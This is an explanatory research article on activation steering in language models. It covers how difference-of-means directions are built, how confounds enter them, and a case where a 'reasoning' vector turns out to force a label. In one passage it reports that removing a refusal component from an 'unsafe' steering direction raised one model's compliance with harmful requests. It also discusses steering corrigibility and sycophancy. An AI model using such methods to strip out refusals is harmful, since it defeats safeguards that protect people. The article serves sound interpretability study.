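# Steering directions built from a model's successes and failures, or from pairs that differ in one concept

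## How a steering direction is made and what its labels can mean

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector, called a steering direction or steering vector, to the numbers the model computes as it runs. The prompt and the trained weights stay the same. Researchers usually obtain the vector by comparing two groups of examples, such as refusals and compliant replies, or right and wrong answers. They have used such vectors to make models refuse more or fewer requests, agree less readily with the user, and switch languages.

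Researchers also use steering to study how models represent concepts. Suppose adding a "careful reasoning" direction makes a model reason better. Whether this means that the model represents carefulness as a single quantity, and that the researcher has found it, depends a good deal on how the researcher formed the two groups of examples used to build the direction. One common method sorts examples by whether the model succeeded. Another uses pairs of texts that differ in only one concept. Either method may produce a vector that raises a test score, but the two vectors can represent quite different things.

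### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses a token's current vector and information from earlier tokens to compute an update, then adds that update to the vector. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

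After its last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. A token whose logit is 2 points higher than another's is therefore about 7.4 times as probable.

To make a steering direction, researchers run two groups of examples through the model and save one activation from each, always from the same layer and from a comparable position, such as the last token. Together the groups form a contrast set. With $P$ for the group that has the wanted label, $N$ for the other group and $h$ for an activation, the difference of means is

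$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j .$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the first group contains (3, 1) and (5, 1), its average is (4, 1). If the second contains (1, 2) and (1, 0), its average is (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 0), because the averages differ by 3 in the first number and are the same in the second.

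Steering adds a multiple of this vector back. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering software EasySteer, write the step for layer $l$ and position $i$ as

$$h_{l,i} \leftarrow h_{l,i} + \alpha v .$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. A positive value pushes the activation towards the first group, and a negative value pushes it away. In the toy case, steering the activation (2, 2) with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives (3.5, 2). Later layers work from the altered vector, so a change at one layer can affect the logits and therefore every token the model goes on to write.

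Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that averaging gives the best single vector for moving each negative activation in a set of contrast pairs to its positive partner, with error measured as the average squared distance. That vector is the average of the paired differences, which equals the difference of the two group averages. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, averaging also did best on most behaviours. On questions about accepting correction, for instance, it brought the average probability of the target answer to 86%, against 79% for a direction taken from a trained classifier. But the theorem holds for any pairs whose averages are finite, so it doesn't guarantee that the shift corresponds to the name a researcher has given the dataset.

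The same vector can also be used as a probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation and predicts some property of the text or of the model's behaviour. This probe measures how far an activation lies along the difference of means and classifies everything past the midpoint as positive. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that such probes classified true and false statements about as well as probes fitted by more complex methods, and that the difference-of-means directions had more influence on the model's output.

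### Contrastive activation addition

The best-known steering method builds on a simpler one, *Activation Addition*, which *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced. Activation Addition subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another, for example using a prompt about love and a prompt about hate. The prompts in a single pair also differ in many incidental ways, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averages the differences over hundreds of pairs.

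The researchers take their pairs from multiple-choice questions. One question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like, with "yes" as option A and "no" as option B. The researchers make two copies of the question, one ending in the letter A and the other in B. Answer A shows corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction or modification by one's developers, so the copy ending in A is the positive example. They subtract the activation at the answer letter in the negative copy from the one in the positive copy, then average the differences over all the questions. To steer the model, they add the resulting vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

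They tried every layer and found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. In the 13-billion version, the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 unseen questions was 0.57 without steering. It rose to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering and 0.56 with subtraction, but adding the vector also lowered it slightly, to 0.60. The vectors also affected free-form answers, which GPT-4 scored for the target behaviour, although large multipliers made the text worse.

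The two copies of a question are a minimal pair, the linguists' term for two texts that differ in one respect. Here they differ by a single token, which determines both whether the answer is corrigible and whether it is the letter A. Panickssery and colleagues reasoned that this cancels everything except the behaviour, but the difference in letter also remains. When they plotted the activations, the points always separated by letter, and began to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way up the layers.

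### Three kinds of label for careful arithmetic

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for careful arithmetic, meaning the habit of checking one's work before giving a result. One of the arithmetic problems is 17 × 24, which equals 408.

An outcome-labelled contrast set groups problems by whether the model solved them. The researcher gives the model a thousand problems, grades its answers, and subtracts the average activation on the problems it failed from the average on the problems it solved. The problem 17 × 24 goes into the solved group if the model answers 408 and into the failed group if it answers 398. A stronger model would produce different groups from the same problems. If a model solved all of them, the failed group would be empty and the researcher couldn't compute a direction.

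In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a direction of this kind, using datasets of medium difficulty to get enough correct and incorrect answers. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, before the model answered, and then graded the answer. They built the direction from general trivia questions, and as few as 160 gave a stable result. It predicted success on new questions about cities and the birth years of notable people, but its predictions were close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, however many trivia questions they used. Some of the models also answered "I don't know" without being instructed to, mostly on questions that scored low on the direction. That pattern fits a signal of confidence or familiarity with the subject at least as well as it fits a signal of reasoning skill.

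Researchers can also grade whole solutions, which lets them hold the question fixed by sampling several attempts at it and comparing the good ones with the bad. Steering with such directions is not unusual. For example, Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, subtract a model's activations on failed logic problems from its activations on solved ones and add the difference to the model's activations.

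An answer-labelled set doesn't depend on how well the model performs. The researcher writes "17 × 24 = 408" and "17 × 24 = 398", runs both lines through the model, and compares the activations at the end of each. The model doesn't generate either answer, so the two groups would contain the same texts whether it would have written 408 every time or can't multiply at all.

Much of the work on truthfulness follows this plan. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and several false answers. Joining questions to answers gave them 5,918 labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark instead wrote plain statements, some of them numerical, such as the false claim that sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, true and false "larger than"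 statements separated along one line, and true and false "smaller than" statements separated along the same line in the opposite direction. A direction made from the first set would therefore have pointed towards falsehood in the second, even though every statement was labelled correctly. The 70-billion-parameter model had a common direction for both sets.

Researchers often describe both outcome-labelled and answer-labelled sets as "correct versus incorrect", but only the outcome label depends on what the model did. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sort earlier probing studies by whether the model generated the answer or the experimenter supplied it. In their own experiments, they grade answers the model generates freely, so each model needs its own dataset. A direction from supplied answers may reflect how the model processes true sentences, or how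 it processes sentences it would have written itself. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a vector built to favour correct answers can favour wrong ones where the model already leaned towards them. A direction from graded outcomes may reflect whatever makes some problems easier than others.

A model can give a wrong answer and still judge it correct, so the outcome label does not record how the model judges its own answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses a separate label for that judgement, which the experimenters obtained by asking the same model whether its response was correct. Depending on the model and the subject, they collected between 249 and 2,146 responses in which the two labels differed.

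To build a concept-labelled set, a researcher labels each text only by whether it contains the target concept. For careful arithmetic, the researcher writes two solutions to 17 × 24 that both reach 408. One then checks the answer by dividing 408 by 24 to get 17, and the other restates the answer in a sentence of similar length. Both solutions are correct, and the labels don't depend on whether the model would have solved the problem.

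Someone still has to decide what counts as checking. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a study of excessive checking in reasoning models, counts a sentence only if the solver has already stated a result or assumption and the sentence begins to verify it, for instance by recomputing it or plugging it back in. "Let me think again" does not count because it verifies nothing.

Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, made a similar arithmetic set, but with a more loosely defined concept. They took word problems with deliberately flawed worked solutions and added a cue at the end, either "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check" in one group, or "Answer", "Result" or "Output" in the other. They averaged the activation at each cue over the problems, then averaged the differences between the two groups over all nine pairings of cues. Because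 both sides have the same problem and working, the problem's difficulty cancels out.

The remaining contrast is between an invitation to look again and a demand for the result, which is a little broader than checking. The method also allows the groups to differ in success. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answered correctly in 40% of cases after the reflective cues and in 5% after the others. Chang and colleagues did not use these scores to assign examples to groups, so the set counts as concept-labelled, but a reader who saw only the scores could mistake it for a comparison of successes with failures.

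Contrastive activation addition uses the same subtraction to produce either of the two kinds in which the experimenter supplies the text. The set is concept-labelled if it pairs corrigible with incorrigible answers, and answer-labelled if it pairs the right and wrong options for factual questions in the same format.

### Reading, steering and specificity

The weakest claim a researcher can make about a direction is that the property can be read from the activations. A probe is enough to show this, and the evidence is often strong. In the model that Li and colleagues studied, the best probe distinguished true answers from false ones with 83% accuracy. But the model's own answers were true about 40 percentage points less often than probes classified answers correctly, so information can be present in the activations without controlling what the model writes.

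There are two common reasons for such a gap. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that actually detects how common a word is. Or the probe may detect the property itself, but in a place that later layers never use. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers treat probes only as a source of hypotheses about causes.

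Only an intervention can show that adding the direction changes behaviour, and steering may fail to correct errors that a probe can detect. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) took medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts, and studied the long attempts in which it got them wrong. Probes separated these failures from correct attempts with up to 81.5% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model away from the failures on 1,273 questions, including steering with the difference between correct and failed attempts, but accuracy did not change. Faulty code is an unlikely explanation, since a refusal direction did change behaviour in the same set-up.

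For some other properties, both claims hold. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that the language of a text could be read from the activations, and that moving along the corresponding direction reliably changed the language in which several families of models wrote.

Readers usually care about an even stronger claim, that the change is specific to the trait in the direction's name. A higher score on the target test does not establish this, because the score could rise for another reason. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, show how that happens with contrastive activation addition. They used a dataset that rates behaviours in their setting as taboo, normal or expected, and built their directions from prompts in which A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. When the test prompts assigned the letters in the same way, steering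 worked on every pair. The log-probability of the target answer rose by 4.63 relative to that of the answer it was meant to replace.

Gao and colleagues then kept the vectors fixed and changed the key, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. If the directions had carried the social judgement, steering should have shifted the model towards the new letters. It still shifted the model towards the old ones, by 3.00 on the same scale, while the shift towards the intended meaning was slightly negative, at −0.33. These figures exclude the effect of random vectors of the same length, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain them.

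The result was different on another dataset, of everyday moral judgements, where the directions followed the meaning more than the letter. In the first dataset, letter and meaning always changed together while the researchers were building the vectors, and a test with the original key could not have shown which of the two the directions followed.

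## What a difference of averages picks up

Any two properties that always occur together in a contrast set, like the answer letter and the social judgement, can become mixed in the direction. A short calculation gives each one's contribution to the direction, under an assumption about how models store the properties of a text.

### The weighted sum

Interpretability researchers call a property of a text a feature. Whether the text is a question is a feature, and so is how positive its tone is. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model stores each feature as a direction, and an activation is simply the sum of the features present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write this as

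$$h_i = \sum_j z_{ij}\, a_j ,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation for text $i$, $a_j$ is a fixed vector belonging to feature $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the value of that feature in the text. For a feature that is either present or absent, $z_{ij}$ is 1 or 0.

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the difference of means between groups $P$ and $N$ is

$$v = \sum_j \left(\bar z_j^{P} - \bar z_j^{N}\right) a_j .$$

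For a present-or-absent feature, $\bar z_j^{P}$ is the fraction of texts in $P$ that have it. The bracket, or the feature's gap, is therefore how much more common the feature is in one group than in the other. Features that are equally common in both groups cancel, but the difference includes all the others, even those the researcher did not intend to include, which are called confounds.

Directions made from real data do contain several components. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between activations from unsafe and safe replies. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few recurring ones. Some of the components concerned hacking or explosives, but others made the model call a request illegal. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the whole "unsafe" direction at layer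 13 barely increased its compliance with harmful requests, from 0.018 to 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they first removed one refusal component from the direction, compliance rose to 0.352. The gains were much smaller at the other layers and in the other model they tried, with no clear gain in one case.

A feature's share of the direction also depends on the length of its vector, since a long vector with a small gap can outweigh a short one with a large gap. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately skewed contrast set for grammatical number, with 95% of the singular subjects in simple phrases such as "The grandfather" and 95% of the plural subjects in longer phrases with a relative clause. The gap was 1 for number and 0.9 for phrase type, so number would have had a slightly larger share if the two vectors had been perpendicular and equal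 in length.

In GPT-2, the difference of means mostly picked up phrase type. As a probe, it classified 93% of subjects correctly on test data with the same skew, 50% on balanced data and 6% when the skew was reversed. A probe that used only phrase type would have scored 95%, 50% and 5%. A trained classifier did little better, scoring 19% on the reversed data.

Number had not vanished from the direction, though. On the reversed data, intervening along it in GPT-2 made a verb of the wrong number about three times as likely as the right one. A researcher who tested only the verbs could easily have concluded that this was a clean direction for number. (In another model, Gemma-2B, the right verb stayed about ten times as likely as the wrong one.)

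### Four hundred arithmetic problems

An outcome-labelled direction for careful arithmetic gives a fuller example. Suppose a model attempts 400 problems, of which half are easy and half are hard, and checks its work on half of each kind. There are then 100 problems in each combination, with these invented results:

| Problems | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, checked | 95 | 5 |
| Easy, unchecked | 85 | 15 |
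| Hard, checked | 40 | 60 |
| Hard, unchecked | 20 | 80 |

Checking really does help here, by 10 percentage points on easy problems and 20 on hard ones. The model checked its work on 135 of the 240 problems it solved (0.563) and on 65 of the 160 it failed (0.406), so checking has a gap of 0.156. Easy problems make up 180 of the solved group (0.75) and 20 of the failed group (0.125), so easiness has a gap of 0.625. The direction is

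$$v = 0.156\, a_{\text{check}} + 0.625\, a_{\text{easy}} .$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely they agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If the checking and easiness vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $v$ and the checking vector is

$$\frac{0.156}{\sqrt{0.156^2 + 0.625^2}} \approx 0.24 .$$

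With the easiness vector it is 0.97. A researcher who named this direction "careful reasoning" would mostly be steering towards easiness.

Averaged over the table, checking raises the success rate by 15 points and easiness raises it by 60. Because the two features are independent and each is present in half the problems, their gaps have the same 1 to 4 ratio as these effects. A direction built from outcomes therefore consists mainly of whatever best separates the problems a model can solve from those it can't, and for most models that is unlikely to be a habit of reasoning.

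There is evidence that adding the easiness component can raise scores by itself. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict how hard people find competition mathematics problems. The predicted and actual difficulty rankings correlated at up to 0.88. The researchers then used such a probe to steer Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, towards "easier", and its accuracy rose on a benchmark of 500 problems. The steered model wrote shorter answers, used more code and got stuck repeating itself less often. The mixed direction in the example could likewise improve accuracy through its easiness component without making the model check its work more.

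The figure of 0.24 assumes that the checking and easiness vectors are perpendicular, but they may not be. Garg and colleagues proved that a layer can store far more features than it has dimensions, as long as each text expresses only a few of them. When there are more features than dimensions, their vectors can't all be perpendicular. If the checking and easiness vectors had a cosine of 0.5, the cosine between $v$ and the checking vector would rise to 0.65, even with the same gaps. If they had a cosine of −0.5, it would be −0.28, and steering towards "success" would move activations slightly away from checking. So a fairly high cosine with a known checking direction doesn't show that $v$ isolates checking.

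When feature vectors overlap, the best direction for detecting a feature may also differ from the best one for adding it. Garg and colleagues give the example of a "cat" vector and a "happy" vector that are not perpendicular. A probe perpendicular to the "happy" vector can still read "cat" exactly, but it doesn't point along the "cat" vector.

### Comparing at equal difficulty

The researcher can remove easiness by comparing successes with failures separately at each level of difficulty. Among the easy problems, the model checked 95 of the 180 it solved (0.53) and 5 of the 20 it failed (0.25), a gap of 0.28. Among the hard problems, it checked 40 of the 60 it solved (0.67) and 60 of the 140 it failed (0.43), a gap of 0.24. The problems within each level are equally easy, so easiness doesn't differ between successes and failures. The average of the two directions therefore contains only the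 checking vector, multiplied by 0.26.

This repair relies on a small sample. The model failed only 20 easy problems, so a change in two of them could move the gap by 0.1. The repair also requires the researcher to know which feature to match on. Yuan and Vlachos suggest the same kind of balancing for the class of question, which almost coincides with success in their logic problems.

Difficulty is more than one feature. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used 4,000 competition problems with both school students' results and the success rates of several models. They trained separate probes to predict human difficulty and a model's own success rate from activations recorded before the model began its answer. The probes' predictions had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. The two kinds of difficulty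 diverged more when a model reasoned for longer. So if a researcher matches problems on human difficulty, some will still be easier than others for the model being steered, and that difference will remain in the direction.

Superficial properties of a question can also predict whether a model will solve it. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured how often a predictor scored a question that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved above one it failed, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. The rate was 84% for a probe on activations, 64% for a classifier using only which words occurred, and 61% for question length alone. Guessing would give 50%. Matching on difficulty would not necessarily remove differences in wording or length.

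If the researcher instead compares several attempts at the same question, and each question contributes equally to both groups, every feature of the question has a gap of zero. But the attempts can still differ in more than checking. Successful attempts may use a different method, differ in length or contain more code, and most of them end in a different number from the failed ones.

### What pairing cancels

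Using minimal pairs applies the same idea to every feature at once. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Both phrases describe a round frame, so under the linear assumption the shape and the object cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other, leaving only the vectors for attractiveness, colour and texture.

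Averaging over large groups of unrelated texts would cancel the irrelevant features only approximately. Suppose a researcher collects 100 solutions with checking and 100 without, and half of all solutions happen to concern money. By chance, the share of solutions about money would typically differ between the two groups by about 0.07. One gap of that size hardly matters, but a hundred irrelevant features with such gaps, on perpendicular vectors as long as the target's, would lower the cosine between the difference of averages and the target from 1 to about 0.82. When the two texts in each pair share a topic, the gap for money is exactly zero. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) gives a geometric description of the same effect, in which taking differences within pairs shrinks the variation in every direction except the one in which the pairs differ.

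But pairing can't cancel a second feature that changes with every edit. Such a feature has a gap of 1, exactly like the target. With perpendicular vectors of equal length the direction is

$$v = a_{\text{target}} + a_{\text{second}} ,$$

and its cosine with the target is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because the second feature changes in those as well. A third feature that always changed would bring the cosine down to 0.58.

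Varying the edits does help. If the second feature changes in only half the pairs, its gap falls to 0.5 and the cosine rises to 0.89. If it changes one way in half the pairs and the opposite way in the other half, it cancels completely. A researcher can remove the answer letter this way by making A the target answer to half the questions and B the target answer to the rest. Joshi and colleagues developed a method that separates several changing concepts without labels for any of them, but their proof requires that no two concepts always change together, because the data would then give no way to tell those two apart.

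Pairs that differ in whether the model checks its answer can also differ in wording. In the earlier pair of solutions to 17 × 24, one divides 408 by 24 and the other restates the answer in a sentence of similar length. If every pair were built this way, only the checked solutions would contain a division and a second equation. A direction made from these pairs could simply encourage the model to write more equations. Varying the method of checking would weaken this confound, for instance by estimating the answer in words in some of the pairs.

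The changed word can be a confound. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects for each concept. The subject cancels, but every positive sentence ends in the word "happy", so the direction may combine the emotion with the identity of that word. Answer-labelled pairs have a similar problem. "17 × 24 = 408" and "17 × 24 = 398" differ in their digits as well as in truth. The digits should largely average out over many calculations, but an answer letter, or a fixed "yes" and "no", does so only if the researcher designs the pairs that way.

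*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists length, syntax, overlap in vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task as other common differences between the two sides. Wang and colleagues build directions that move a model from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". In both prompts, the model has to guess a word from four clues. The clues are money, finance, teller and account in the positive prompt, and money, finance, bonds and reserve in the negative prompt. The shared clues keep the topic constant. The researchers discard a pair if the clues give away the answer, or if one list is more than two tokens longer than the other. These and several other filters leave about 130 of every 500 pairs. Such filters work only for differences that the researcher has thought of.

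In a plain average, a pair whose two activations are far apart contributes more than a pair whose activations are close together. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* reports that the activations for correct and wrong answers are farther apart when the model strongly prefers one of the two. A direction averaged from a few hundred balanced pairs may therefore mainly reflect the pairs with the largest differences.

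### When features do not simply add

All these calculations assume that a feature contributes the same vector in every text. If checking an easy problem adds something beyond what checking and easiness each contribute, the activation includes another term, called an interaction. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits activations into an average, a term for each factor alone, and interaction terms for their combinations.

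An interaction can make up a large share of an outcome-labelled direction. In the example, easy problems with checking account for 95 of the 240 successes and 5 of the 160 failures. A vector that appeared only for that combination would have a gap of 0.365, more than twice the gap for checking itself. The comparisons at equal difficulty would reveal the interaction, because the direction from easy problems would contain the extra vector and the direction from hard problems would not. Pairing would not remove the interaction, because each pair's difference would contain the checking vector plus whatever checking adds in that context. The average would therefore depend on which contexts the researcher chose.

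Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured interactions of this kind in six language models. They took words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, and split their average activations into a part for the word, a part for the class and a part specific to that word in that class. The last part was almost absent before the first layer. Deeper in the models it reached 10% to 25% of the total for nouns and verbs, and 5% to 9% for subjects and objects. After the researchers removed the general direction separating nouns from verbs, a probe trained on a single word's uses could still distinguish its noun uses from its verb uses with up to 94% accuracy. A single "verb" direction therefore leaves out much of what the model represents about verbs. Additivity is a fair approximation for these grammatical features, but it gets worse with depth.

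Steering directions for behaviour also seem to depend on context. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used seven types of prompt to build directions for the same behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model. The seven types gave distinct directions, although these worked about equally well on average. The directions should have been nearly the same if each behaviour contributed one fixed vector and everything else cancelled, so either the behaviour's vector changes with the prompt type or each prompt type brings its own confounds. Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, which a researcher can check before steering.

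Some features don't lie along a line. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects several counterexamples, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle or arrange the numbers used in addition in a spiral. On the circle, subtracting the average for Thursday from the average for Monday gives a straight line from Thursday to Monday. Adding this difference to the activation for Thursday gives Monday, but adding it to the activation for Saturday gives a point off the circle that corresponds to no day.

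Whether a feature looks linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues discuss an early study of a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the probes instead tested whether the piece belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

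## Contradiction detection, where success coincides with the type of question

In the arithmetic example, the model solved mostly easy problems but also some hard ones. Yuan and Vlachos studied a model that got nearly every question of one type right and every question of another type wrong, so sorting its answers by success also sorted the questions almost entirely by type.

### A model that nearly always gives the same answer

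The task is natural language inference. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis or contradicts it. Yuan and Vlachos generated the questions from templates, filling them with relations such as "spouse" and "shares border with" from Wikidata, a public database. Their main model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, which they tested on 16,384 questions from four families:

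| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Questions | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob. | Bob is a friend of Alice. | entailment | 9,374 | 99.7% |
| Alice is taller than Bob. Bob is taller than Charlie. | Alice is taller than Charlie. | entailment | 2,053 | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob. | Alice is married to Alice. | contradiction | 2,869 | 0% |
| Alice is next to Bob. Bob is next to Charlie. | Alice is next to Charlie. | contradiction | 2,088 | 0% |

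The model answered "entailment" almost every time. It missed all 4,957 contradictions, but its overall accuracy was 69.6% because about 70% of the questions are entailments.

The label for the last family is debatable. "Next to" isn't transitive, so the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, but it can still be true, since three people at a small round table all sit next to one another. Many inference datasets have a third answer, "neutral", for such cases, but this one doesn't. A model that learned to answer "contradiction" here would score higher without necessarily reasoning better.

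Yuan and Vlachos found low scores on contradictions in many other models. On a larger set of 65,536 questions, 12 of 18 models recognised fewer than 1% of the contradictions. Five of those 12 also recognised fewer than 10% of the entailments, so their problem was more general.

### The apparent cure

Yuan and Vlachos prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then a label. They built an outcome-labelled direction at layer 13 of 16, scaled it to a length of 1.5 and added it at every token the model generated.

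Steering only on the two failing families raised accuracy there to 100%. Accuracy on the other two didn't change, because the model ran on them unsteered. This selective steering, which the researchers call gating, requires knowing which family a question belongs to. But every question in the failing families has the same correct answer, so anyone who knows that a question is from one of them already knows the answer.

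To find out what the vector does without this help, they propose a procedure called Cross-Rule Transfer:

1. Find the question families on which the unsteered model scores at least 95%.
2. Steer the model on all questions from those families, without gating.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy, and count how many errors consist of the label that the steering was meant to produce.
4. If accuracy stays at or above 95%, classify the vector as a repair of the model's reasoning. If it falls and most errors are that label, classify the vector as a label override.

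Llama met the 95% threshold on both entailment families. On a sample of 500 of these questions, steering reduced its accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 of the steered model's wrong answers were "contradiction". Four further samples gave similar results. Yuan and Vlachos also built a vector from failures on MNLI, a large inference dataset of more natural sentences. On MNLI questions that the model had answered with at least 95% accuracy, steering reduced its score to 35.4%.

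Researchers often check for side effects by testing whether an intervention damages performance on unrelated tasks such as trivia. That check would have missed this problem, because the model has no reason to answer a trivia question with "contradiction". The competent families use the same labels as the failing families, so a push towards one label shows up as errors on the competent families.

The collapse is good evidence that the vector does not help the model distinguish valid inferences from invalid ones at this strength. It is weaker evidence about what the vector represents, which could be a preference for the word "contradiction" or the judgement that a hypothesis conflicts with its premise. Adding enough of either to every question would make the model misjudge valid inferences.

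### Adding a constant to the label's logit

If the vector only makes one word more likely, a much simpler intervention should work as well. Yuan and Vlachos tested this with direct logit biasing, which adds a constant to the target label's logit without changing the activations. They chose a constant of 3, which multiplies the label's odds by about 20, to match the shift that steering produced. With gating, logit biasing also brought accuracy to 100%.

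They then applied both interventions to 100 questions from each of three other tests: CLUTRR, on family relations; SpartQA, on the positions of objects; and ProntoQA, on chains of deductions. Llama scored 50%, 29% and 46% respectively, whether it received the vector or the constant. These matching scores are limited evidence that the two interventions are equivalent, because Llama answered "contradiction" to every question when steered, and any intervention that forced this answer would give the same scores. Comparing outputs under random sampling is more informative. Agreement was still very high, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

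Yuan and Vlachos also varied where they added the vector. Steering at the final label token alone was enough for full recovery on the contradiction questions. Steering only while the model wrote its reasoning had no effect on its score. These results are their clearest evidence that the vector does not work by improving the written reasoning. They still don't show whether the vector changes the model's judgement or only the word it outputs, because the model could form or revise its judgement at the label token, and three more layers process the altered activation before the model picks a word.

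When Yuan and Vlachos applied the constant to all 16,384 questions without gating, accuracy was 68.3%. All the errors were on 5,196 questions that the model had previously answered correctly, so it must now have answered every contradiction correctly, along with about 6,200 of the 11,427 entailments. Because the constant was the same for every question, the model must already have favoured "entailment" less strongly on the contradictions, despite its apparent blindness to them, though still strongly enough to answer "entailment" every time.

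Signal-detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer requires before giving a particular answer. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in decisions about whether to act. For example, they asked whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room and, in another question, whether to use one in a dangerously wet room. They built a direction from each model's own "Yes" and "No" answers and used these directions to steer five models on a separate test of when to call a software tool.

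All five models became readier to act, but accuracy changed by at most four percentage points, and only three models shifted clearly more than they did with a random vector of the same length. In a later comparison, Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples to choose the sign and strength of the steering for each model and test. A constant on the answer token, tuned the same way, did as well in 19 of 20 cases. The effect Yuan and Vlachos found in one small model on one logic task may therefore be fairly common when a direction comes from a decision between two answers.

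A constant can even improve scores on open-ended problems. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) trains a fixed adjustment to the logits of all tokens, with the accuracy of the final answer as the reward. The adjustment mostly promotes surface features of correct solutions, such as digits, mathematical delimiters and a decisive ending. It can hardly contain the mathematics, since it is the same at every step and for every problem.

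To separate a model's preference for a word from its willingness to make a judgement, researchers have to change what the word means. Dong and colleagues did this by asking "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" meant using the tool. In four of the 16 models they tested, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No". The other 12 models remained cautious after the researchers removed that preference.

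Yuan and Vlachos replaced their labels with "A" and "B" and with "Yes" and "No", and the model still recognised no contradictions. But they don't report building a vector with one set of labels and testing it with another. Gao and colleagues did this on MNLI, reassigning the answer letters as they had for social norms. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the steering followed the old letter more than the meaning under every reassignment. In Qwen2.5-7B, it followed the meaning more.

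### Which answers went into the two groups

Yuan and Vlachos explain the label override by what they call the label-outcome confound: success and failure coincide with different labels, so subtracting one group from the other yields a preference between the labels. Whether this follows depends on which label they mean. On a task with two answers, the correct label $t$, the word the model writes $w$ and its success $s$ are tied together. If $t$ and $w$ are +1 for "entailment" and −1 for "contradiction", and $s$ is +1 for success and −1 for failure, then

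$$s = t\,w .$$

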